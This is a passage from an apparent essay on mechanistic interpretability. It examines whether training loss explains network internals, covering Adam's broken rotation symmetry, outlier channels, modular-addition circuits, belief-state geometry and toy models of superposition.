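This shows that separate step sizes cause the poor recovery. However, separate step sizes make the result depend on the axes and also speed up weak patterns. Singh separated these two effects by sharing one scale along each row of U and V, which restores the rotation symmetry while still letting different rows take different step sizes. The error was then 0.461, so breaking the symmetry, the effect in the paper's title, accounts for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

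Shampoo and Signum were also exceptions on larger matrices. Shampoo respects the symmetry but did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, though Singh had not tuned one of its settings. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, does not respect the symmetry, but it recovered the matrices almost perfectly when Singh trained for 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. Singh checked one possible explanation, that Signum's updates had collapsed onto a single pattern, and found that they hadn't. We can tell from the symmetry whether a solution can depend on the choice of axes, but not which solution an optimizer will reach.

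Adam's solution can also be the better one. Singh also filled in missing entries in four aerial and satellite images that record many wavelengths of light. At matched training loss, the distance between Adam's matrix and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the matrices from two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. Taking smaller steps did not eliminate this difference. With each method at its best learning rate, sometimes Adam predicted the missing entries better and sometimes gradient descent did.

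### Twins inside a transformer

Attention heads have the same symmetry. A head computes each attention score by multiplying a query by a key, so the scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, which stays the same when both matrices are rotated together.

Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. In each pair, one network's heads started as rotated copies of the other's, so the two networks computed exactly the same function. Both then received the same data in the same order. In control pairs, the networks differed only by a random weight change of size 10⁻⁷, to show how far rounding errors alone would drive them apart.

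After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed about ten thousand times as much as those of the control pair. By the end of training, the twins' products of the query and key matrices differed by an average of 56% of their size. Yet the twins' accuracy on held-out sums differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. With SGD or scalar-Adam, the twins stayed as close as the controls.

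Suppose a researcher explains the exact pattern of matches in a head of one Adam twin by its effect on the loss. The other twin began as the same function, trained on the same data and performs as well with a different pattern. The loss can't explain the details on which the two heads differ, though it might explain what they have in common.

### Outlier channels

At each position, the residual stream of a full-sized language model holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, called channels. In most trained transformers, a few channels hold far larger values than the rest, and they are the same channels whatever the text is. They make a model harder to compress by storing its numbers with fewer bits, because the available range has to stretch to cover them. This well-known pattern seems to come partly from the optimizer, though it is natural to guess that such large values represent something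 important.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why the large values line up with single channels. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a network with the same outputs in which each large value is spread thinly over all the channels. Because the outputs are the same, the loss doesn't favor the concentrated version.

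They measured the concentration by kurtosis, which compares the fourth powers of the values with their squares:

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

Here x runs over the channels at one position and μ is their mean. If features pointed in random directions, the channels would follow a bell curve and the kurtosis would be about 3. A single extreme channel can raise it to over 200, as when 999 channels are at plus or minus 1 and one is at 30. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

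In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues tested several explanations for the outliers. Normalization layers, which rescale the stream before each block, treat channels slightly differently, but the outliers remained after the researchers removed that difference. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. The researchers also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The remaining explanation was the Adam optimizer, which the researchers accepted only tentatively.

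Caples and Neuhaus tested that suspicion in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a small model that writes children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD plus momentum. The model trained with SGD reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps. This is good evidence that a low loss doesn't require outliers. But SGD and Adam differ in more than how they treat axes, so the experiment doesn't show which difference causes the outliers.

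Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, isolated it with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, applies Adam's averaging and division to the result, and rotates the resulting step back before updating the weights. This keeps Adam's update rule, but its axes no longer match the network's channels.

Kaul and colleagues also made two changes to the architecture. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing relevant to read. Their version adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. They also gave each normalization layer one learned scale for all the channels instead of one per channel. The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction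 error and rises and falls with the loss.

| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one scale | 26.6 | 140 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | modified | one scale | 25.3 | 5 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one scale | 26.8 | 3 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | one scale | 27.3 | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one scale per channel | 26.7 | 381 |

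Changing only Adam's axes reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 and left perplexity nearly the same, so the outliers in this architecture are an artifact of the optimizer. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3 at positions after the first token, with no loss of performance.

The last two rows are evidence against Adam being the only cause. When each channel has its own scale, the network itself treats channels differently, and outliers form even under OrthoAdam. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that altering these scales for the outlier channels reduced the number of outliers in later outputs. With ordinary softmax, many of the extreme values that remain under OrthoAdam occur at the first token, and these "massive activations" have a partly separate explanation. But in a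 small Llama-style model with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam left kurtosis at the later positions unchanged at about 170.

In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a standard model with 160 million parameters developed an outlier channel with an excess kurtosis of 81. Another change to attention, normalizing the queries and keys, suppressed it at about the same perplexity. Adam's choice of axes is therefore one cause of outlier channels, and in ordinary models it acts together with features of the architecture.

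Results with newer optimizers are mixed. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that, to a close approximation, optimizers that rescale each coordinate separately are the worst case for outliers. When a layer's inputs are correlated, its activations can have either correlated channels or a few very large ones, and Adam tends to produce the large ones. The optimizer SOAP, which rotates the gradient before rescaling it, spreads the variation out. But when *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon on eight language benchmarks, Muon gave lower kurtosis on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two and about the same on the other two.

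OrthoAdam removed the outliers without needing more steps, which suggests that Adam's speed doesn't depend on them. Adam does benefit from the standard axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that randomly rotating all the parameters together slowed its training by 16% on GPT-2 and by 96% on an image transformer. But rotating only among the weights that feed the same neuron did not slow it, and rotations computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than with the standard axes. Even if fast training always produced outliers, they would be a side effect of it, and their own effect on the loss would still not explain them.

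An optimizer artifact can still become indispensable to the finished network. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that deleting the dominant channel from the input to the attention layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised perplexity from 15.7 to 449, while replacing the channel with its average value raised it only to 16.9. The network relies heavily on the channel being large, but hardly at all on how it varies from token to token. The deletion result alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the channel carries vital information about the text.

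### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two training processes that differ by much more than the one detail OrthoAdam changes. The networks are simple enough that one can see everything each neuron does. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture of that neuron's activity.

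One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors picked parents from 15 candidates at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks' weights and structure. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in ordinary layers. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

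The networks are very different inside. The evolved one has left-right symmetry in its early layers and separate neurons that correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained one, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas similar changes to the trained network distort the whole image.

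Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large language models too.

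Singh's results suggest the objection that the trained network might look tidy in rotated axes. Kumar and colleagues considered this and found that the contrast remained when they examined combinations of neurons as well as single ones, and when they moved the weights in random directions as well as one at a time.

The comparison is very good evidence that a network's outputs do not determine its internal organization, since the outputs match on every pixel. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. The evolved network grew from smaller ones, people chose its ancestors by eye, and nobody set a target image in advance. Any of these could explain the difference, and Kumar and colleagues say that SGD may not be the cause, because evolution towards a fixed target probably produces fractured networks too. Their evidence about language models is mostly suggestive behaviour, such as GPT-3 adding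 up pencils and pens correctly but miscounting chickens and ducks.

The difference matters once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that compute y = |x|, whose graph is a V. They built some by hand so that the same weights produce both halves of the V, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network to change the V's slope and then restore it, using only points with x ≥ 0. The hand-built networks preserved the other half of the V much better, provided the new slope was not too far from the old one.

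### Whether regularization restores a unique optimum

A defender of explanations by loss can reply that training usually includes regularization. If training uses weight decay, which penalizes large weights, one of the equal-loss solutions will have a lower penalized loss than the others, and the defender can use that difference to explain why the optimizer picked it.

This is right in the two-weight example. On the line 2a + b = 5, a² + b² is smallest at (2, 1), where it equals 5, compared with about 5.6 at (5/3, 5/3). If a small penalty proportional to a² + b² is added to the loss, any optimizer that fully minimizes the penalized loss will end very close to (2, 1), including sign descent if its steps shrink over time.

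But AdamW, the version of Adam most common in language model training, shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding the penalty to the loss. This shrinkage is separate from the division by gradient size. If we add it to sign descent in the same example, the weights start equal, move by equal amounts and shrink by equal proportions, so they stay equal. As long as the shrinkage is mild, training still ends near (5/3, 5/3), not at the unique optimum of the penalized loss.

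Weight decay also does not favour one rotated copy of a network over another, because rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. It therefore can't explain why large activations line up with single channels. It does favour low rank, so adding it to Singh's matrix experiment, which did not use it, might have reduced the differences between optimizers. Singh did compute the matrix that fits the measurements with the smallest total strength of patterns, which a very small penalty on U and V would favour. Its recovery error was 0.03, compared with 0.13 for gradient descent, so gradient descent was not simply finding the penalized optimum.

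For classifiers, theorists often appeal to the margin, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin, so margins have to be compared between weights of the same size, and size can be measured in more than one way. Suppose the model should give the input (2, 1) as high a score as possible. If size is the ordinary length of the weight vector, weights of size 1 score 2.24 in the direction (2, 1) and 2.12 in the direction (1, 1). If size is the largest weight, they score 2.5 and 3, so the better direction depends on the measure. For simple linear classifiers, gradient descent tends towards the largest margin by length, and Adam, when each step uses all the data, tends towards the largest margin by the largest weight. A margin criterion can predict a good deal, including what small networks learn for modular addition,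 but the explanation still depends on the optimizer because the optimizer determines which measure to use.

Researchers can also add a loss term that favors some internal representations over others. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations. They penalized the first network when the reconstruction was poor. It drew nearly the same butterfly as a network trained without the penalty, but its neurons showed much more regular patterns. The penalty explains that regularity, since both networks had low loss on the image.

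Even a preference for tidy internal representations may not single out one solution. Lehman and Stanley point out that, between −1 and 1, the function y = |x| is identical to one period of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent either function in a simple and unified way and fit every training point in that range, but the two would differ as soon as x went past 1.

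## Small tasks whose best solution can be derived

For a few small tasks, researchers can derive the best solution under stated constraints, then check whether training a neural network found it. Parker used the same approach to study dung flies. These tasks provide the strongest cases for explaining a mechanism by its optimality, but how strong they are depends on whether each constraint had independent support.

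### Adding numbers on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The network receives two numbers a and b, scores every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1, and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this for p = 113. It places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and running past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The score for each answer is

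cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the correct answer. When p is an odd prime there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, because k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle. Modulo 7 there are three, and for 5 + 4 they give these scores:

| Frequency | c = 2 (correct) | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
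| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer a higher score than any wrong one, but by only 0.38 over the closest. When the network adds the frequencies, the wrong answers' scores largely cancel.

There is very good evidence that the transformer works this way. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its scores with a weighted sum of these cosines at the five frequencies it used, its loss on unseen sums went down. Deleting those five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance.

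### The margin theorem

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why a network would learn this method when others also give correct answers. They proved a theorem about a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. A neuron has a weight u for each possible first number, a weight v for each second number and a weight w for each answer, and it adds

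(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score for c. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is eight for each frequency, and it covers training on all p² pairs of numbers. It describes the networks with the largest margin for their size, meaning the right answer's smallest lead on any pair. In every such network:

- Each active neuron uses a single frequency. Its u, v and w are all cosine waves at that frequency, and the phase (the starting angle) of w equals the phases of u and v added together.
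- Every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

Expanding the square explains the first prediction. The expansion contains the term 2u_a v_b, and the product of two cosines includes the cosine of the sum of their angles. Multiplying by w_c then gives a term in cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and the condition on the phases makes this term peak at the right answer. The other terms depend on the neuron's phases and cancel in a sum over neurons with suitably varied phases.

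The table of scores for 5 + 4 explains the second prediction. Suppose a network has a fixed total output to divide among the frequencies. The right answer leads by 0.38 if the network gives everything to frequency 1, but by 3.5/3, or about 1.17, if it gives a third to each frequency.

Morwani and colleagues then trained such networks with gradient descent and a small penalty on weight size. The margin approached the value they had derived, √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)), and all the frequencies were present. In almost every neuron, nearly all the strength of the input weights was at one frequency. They also built a network that answers every sum correctly without single-frequency neurons. Its margin is smaller, which explains why training would favour the single-frequency solution even though both are always right.

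The theorem identifies the best solution, but it does not prove that gradient descent will reach it. The experiments supply that part.

### Where the constraints came from

The theorem measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the cubes. He, Wang and colleagues call this regularization non-standard in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Morwani and colleagues chose it because it lets them optimize each neuron separately and then combine the results.

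A penalty on cubes works because doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, so the penalty for a given output is the same whether one neuron or many produce it. The ordinary penalty on squares would be smaller for one large neuron than for several small ones with the same total output, which could change how many neurons and frequencies the best network uses.

The ReLU, a more common type of neuron, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its weights only quadruples its output, so the ordinary penalty matches this scaling. Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with that penalty, and the neurons were nearly single-frequency, with about 90% of their strength at one frequency.

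He and colleagues departed further from the theorem's assumptions by training 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 with AdamW. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. The squared activation and the cubic penalty made the proof easier, but the main predictions hold without them, so they probably aren't part of the explanation.

Penalizing large weights does matter when the network sees only part of the data. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on 30% of the pairs, few enough for a network to memorize. With weight decay, the transformers memorized the training pairs first and learned to add the others much later, a delay known as grokking. Without weight decay, the circular method did not seem to form. Removing a constraint to see whether the predicted structure disappears is a better test than any available to Parker, who could not remove a male's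 need to search for the next female. The kind of penalty also matters, because a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never led to grokking.

### A handful of frequencies

The theorem's second prediction fails for transformers. Nanda and colleagues' main network used only five of its 56 frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In five training runs modulo 109, the networks used four or five frequencies each, and no two used the same set. One network trained on 80% of the pairs modulo 113 used only two. All of these networks were more than 99.95% accurate on unseen sums.

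This does not refute the theorem, which is about a different architecture. But it means that the best solution to modular addition does not always use every frequency, and anyone who wants to keep the optimality explanation has to find a constraint under which using only a few frequencies is best.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer had enough embedding dimensions to keep all 56 frequencies, so a lack of space does not explain why it kept only five. Each frequency's circle needs only two dimensions, and the embedding had 128. Embedding size did matter in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which found that networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies. It also found that one frequency was not enough for these networks, two still left a high loss, and three brought it close to zero. Weight decay may have penalized the extra circles too heavily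 for Nanda and colleagues' transformer to keep them, but nobody has derived the number five from it.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a different standard of efficiency. It describes trained networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from a few of its remainders. On this account, the number of frequencies needed grows only as the logarithm of p. That fits the handful of frequencies networks use much better than the margin theorem does. But researchers already knew that networks use so few, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of how the number changes in new architectures would be.

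### Which frequencies, and in what order

Deriving the optimum cannot explain why one training run uses frequency 14 and another uses 13. If a + b = c modulo p, then 3a + 3b = 3c modulo p, so multiplying every number by 3 leaves the full set of sums unchanged but turns each frequency into another. A set of frequencies therefore has the same best achievable loss as the set made by multiplying each of them by 3 modulo p.

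Which of these sets a network learns depends largely on its starting weights. Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency, and Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived training. They confirmed the cause by editing the starting embedding. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

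He and colleagues explain how a single neuron ends up with one frequency. All the frequencies in its weights grow at once, and each grows faster when it is already strong and when its input and output phases are closer to the alignment that addition needs. The frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment increases its lead over the others exponentially. The optimal solution explains why the neuron has only one frequency, but which one it has depends on the random initialization.

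The data can also favour some frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how two-layer networks learn from very small starting weights. At first all the neurons have outputs near zero, and each neuron's weights slowly turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. Some neurons then grow quickly, the loss drops, and the rest start turning towards a direction that would reduce the error still left. For modular addition with squaring neurons, the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies in order of their strength in the input encoding (the list of numbers that represents each input), strongest first.

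Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20 and an encoding made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. In the theory, the loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths not yet learned, divided by p, so it falls from about 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31 and finally zero. The estimated wait before the network learns a frequency is proportional to the inverse cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long, other things being equal. Gradient descent closely followed the predicted sequence.

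Most experiments on modular addition use one-hot inputs, where the position of a single 1 identifies the number. Every frequency is equally strong in that encoding, so the theory predicts no particular order, and the starting weights determine it. The theory is also restricted to two-layer networks, and real loss curves often lack visible steps. But unlike the margin theorem, it explains how the number of frequencies in a network can depend on when training stops. If training stopped after the second drop in loss, the network would contain two frequencies instead of three because of that timing, and it would be wrong to argue that two was optimal.

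### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks can use circles in two different ways. The method that Nanda and colleagues found is the clock: it adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying parts of their embeddings together. The pizza method instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, and uses that point's direction to find the answer. Its score is the clock's score multiplied by

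|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and the scores are too small to be reliable. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the factor for 0 and 3 is only 0.22. At frequency 2 the same pair gives 0.90, so a second circle can cover for the first. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

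This weakness is a byproduct of how the network combines its inputs. Zhong and colleagues proved that any function that treats a and b alike and only adds their sines and cosines contains a factor that shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues made attention adjustable, from normal to a fixed pattern that ignores the input, to see what determines which method a network learns. Networks with normal attention tended to score as clocks, and networks with fixed attention as pizzas. In wider networks, the switch happened at a setting closer to normal attention. They suggest that attention provides the multiplication a clock needs, while ReLU layers can easily compute the absolute values a pizza needs. They proposed this constraint after the observation, but they could vary it directly, and the result changed as their explanation implied.

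In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape formed by the group's inputs, including in clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both models gave the same flat disc, the shape the pizza method produces. They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and found that the two kinds of transformer could barely be told apart by the inputs that most activated each neuron. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

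There is strong evidence that the two networks share a first step, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the output scores depended heavily on a − b in one network and only weakly in the other. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to cover.

A third design does have a different first step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues passed the two embeddings to the hidden layer side by side instead of adding them. The layer could then process a and b separately, and the disc became a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. This network did not have the pizza's weakness. So the architecture determined part of what had looked like a free choice between solutions.

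Many networks fit neither description. Among Zhong and colleagues' transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some embeddings looked like lines or tangled curves. But the test for circles was strict, and Ding and colleagues found that the standard way of extracting directions from an embedding can mix circles together. Some of these networks may therefore use circles that the test missed.

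The optimizer also affects how many neurons a network uses to carry out the method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, and every rule that led to generalization produced the same trigonometric computation. With Adam, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the layer used 254. The two training losses were within a few percent of each other, but accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with the rescaling. The smaller circuit is therefore an effect of the optimizer, and it would be a mistake to explain it as an efficient use of neurons.

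### Beliefs about a hidden state

The next case is about what a network should keep track of in a family of prediction tasks. In one example, a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. It then prints a letter, which matches its state with probability 0.9 and is otherwise one of the other two letters with equal probability. An observer sees only the letters and has to predict the next one.

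An observer does best by keeping a probability for each of the three states and updating them with Bayes' rule after every letter. These probabilities are the belief state. If they start at one third each, a printed A changes them to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). A second A would then give about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), while a B instead would give (0.22, 0.74, 0.04). Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

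In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the output of a process of this form. They looked for a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern sharpened during training, although nobody had given the network the hidden states. The fractal comes entirely from the rules of the process, so the target was fixed before anyone looked inside the network.

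A similar picture could arise if the network represented only the probabilities for the next letter, which may be all it needs. Shai and colleagues used a second process to separate these probabilities from beliefs. It prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Different beliefs can then give the same probabilities for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The residual stream still distinguished these beliefs, although the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from several layers.

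Bayes' rule describes the best possible predictor, but a transformer's architecture limits how it can make predictions. Bayesian updating processes one letter at a time, using each result to compute the next, whereas an attention layer reads all the earlier letters at once and adds up a contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) changed the equations for optimal prediction to fit this constraint in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*.

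In the three-state example, information about the hidden state fades by a factor of 0.7 (0.8 minus 0.1) per step, so the best additive scheme gives a letter n steps back a weight proportional to 0.7ⁿ. This scheme cannot match exact updating. The first A raises the probability of state A by 0.57. If a second A added the same amount to what remained of the first increase, the probability would be about 1.3, which is impossible. The layers after attention have to correct for this.

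Piotrowski and colleagues found that trained transformers follow the constrained equations. Attention decreased with distance as predicted, and the activations just after the first attention layer formed the shape those equations predict, which differs from the exact fractal. Later layers brought the representation closer to the exact beliefs.

This prediction was repaired, but the repair is a good one because anyone can see from the architecture that attention adds contributions, whatever the activations look like, and because the new equations predicted the attention weights as well as the shape. The revised model of sperm displacement in dung flies is similar in this respect. The original theory applies to any good predictor, but the corrected one has to be worked out for each architecture, and so far the detailed version covers a simple family of processes.

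### Trading loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that is harder to check. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In one setting, the model is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It is trained on a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of colours.

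Two strategies make sense. A memorizing model stores the training urns, infers which one the balls probably came from, and predicts from that urn's mix. A generalizing model ignores individual urns and estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far and a prior about urns in general. Memorizing has the lower training loss, especially when there are few urns, but it requires storing every urn. Transformers often generalize first and switch to memorizing later, which is puzzling if training simply picks the strategy with the lowest loss.

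Wurgaft and colleagues treat the model's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies. After N training examples, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the loss of memorizing is, and ΔK is how much greater its complexity is, with each strategy's complexity first raised to a power β. Early in training, N is small and the simpler strategy dominates. The first term grows with N, so memorizing replaces the simpler strategy if ΔL is large enough for the switch to happen before training ends.

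The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at N = (ΔK/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). Adding urns delays the switch because it makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. If ΔK doubled and ΔL halved, the switch would come four times later with α = 0 and sixteen times later with α = 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the delay would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and they found this in their experiments. The formula also closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training on the urn task, linear regression and a classification task, without using the networks' weights.

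The values of γ, α and β came from fitting the formula to the trained models' behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues had general reasons for the form of the equation, including the diminishing returns of further training and earlier evidence that networks favour simple functions, but those reasons do not determine the values. The two strategies were also already known from earlier studies of trained transformers. The account is still much better than an explanation devised afterwards, because it uses only three fitted values for many conditions and its prediction about delays could have failed. But the complexity penalty is less secure than the limits of attention, which follow directly from the architecture.

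It is also unclear what the penalty measures, since the training loss does not penalize complexity in this sense. Perhaps gradient descent takes longer to build a memorizing solution, in which case ΔK would describe the speed of the optimizer, and the early preference for generalizing would be an implicit bias. Training with optimizers that build the memorizing solution at different speeds could test this. If the fitted penalty changed while the tasks and strategies stayed the same, it could not be a property of the strategies alone.

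## Packing many features into few dimensions

A language model has to keep track of far more properties of a text than there are numbers in its residual stream at each position. It could represent only the most useful properties, or it could use superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Superposition is one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, although that can also happen by accident in a network with enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

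In a small enough network, researchers can calculate the loss of each possible arrangement of features and compare the lowest-loss arrangement with the one training produces, as they did for modular addition.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of n numbers into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then to restore the list. Each number xᵢ is the strength of one feature. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W, multiplies the result by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias to each output and sets negative outputs to zero:

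x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. If only feature i is active, the output for another feature j is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢ + bⱼ), so two features interfere to the extent that their directions overlap.

Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

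L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of that linear network behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as the features' directions overlap. Once m features fill the m dimensions, interference from another feature raises the second sum by at least as much as representing it lowers the first.

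The ReLU removes some of the interference. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one pushes the output for the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero. When both are active, they interfere with each other, and at equal strength they cancel, so the network loses both. Both are active in a quarter of the inputs if each is active in half of them, but in only 1% if each is active in a tenth. Superposition should therefore become worthwhile as features become sparser.

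Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on five features of varying importance, and the results matched this reasoning. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon.

### Five features in two dimensions

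The losses are easiest to compare when the features are equally important and so sparse that exactly one is active at a time. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for this case in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. An ignored feature adds an average of 1/3 to the loss when it is active (the average of x² between 0 and 1). With five features, each is active a fifth of the time, so each ignored feature adds 1/15 to the overall loss.

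| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 0.2000 |
| Square (two opposite pairs) | 4 | 0.0667 |
| Square, with a constant output of 0.1 for the fifth feature | 4 | 0.0567 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.0158 |

The pentagon's advantage depends on its bias and the length of its directions. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the pentagon would have a loss of about 0.064, hardly better than the square. The best pentagon has directions of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. When one feature is active at full strength, its own output is 1.37 − 0.28 = 1.09, the outputs of its two neighbours are 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14, and the other two are zero. At half strength, the neighbours' signals are too weak to overcome the bias, so their outputs are also zero. The negative bias removes weak interference,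 and the longer directions make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's output.

This is a good explanation by optimality because it uses a short list of constraints to account for the angles, the lengths and the sign of the bias, all of which could have been different.

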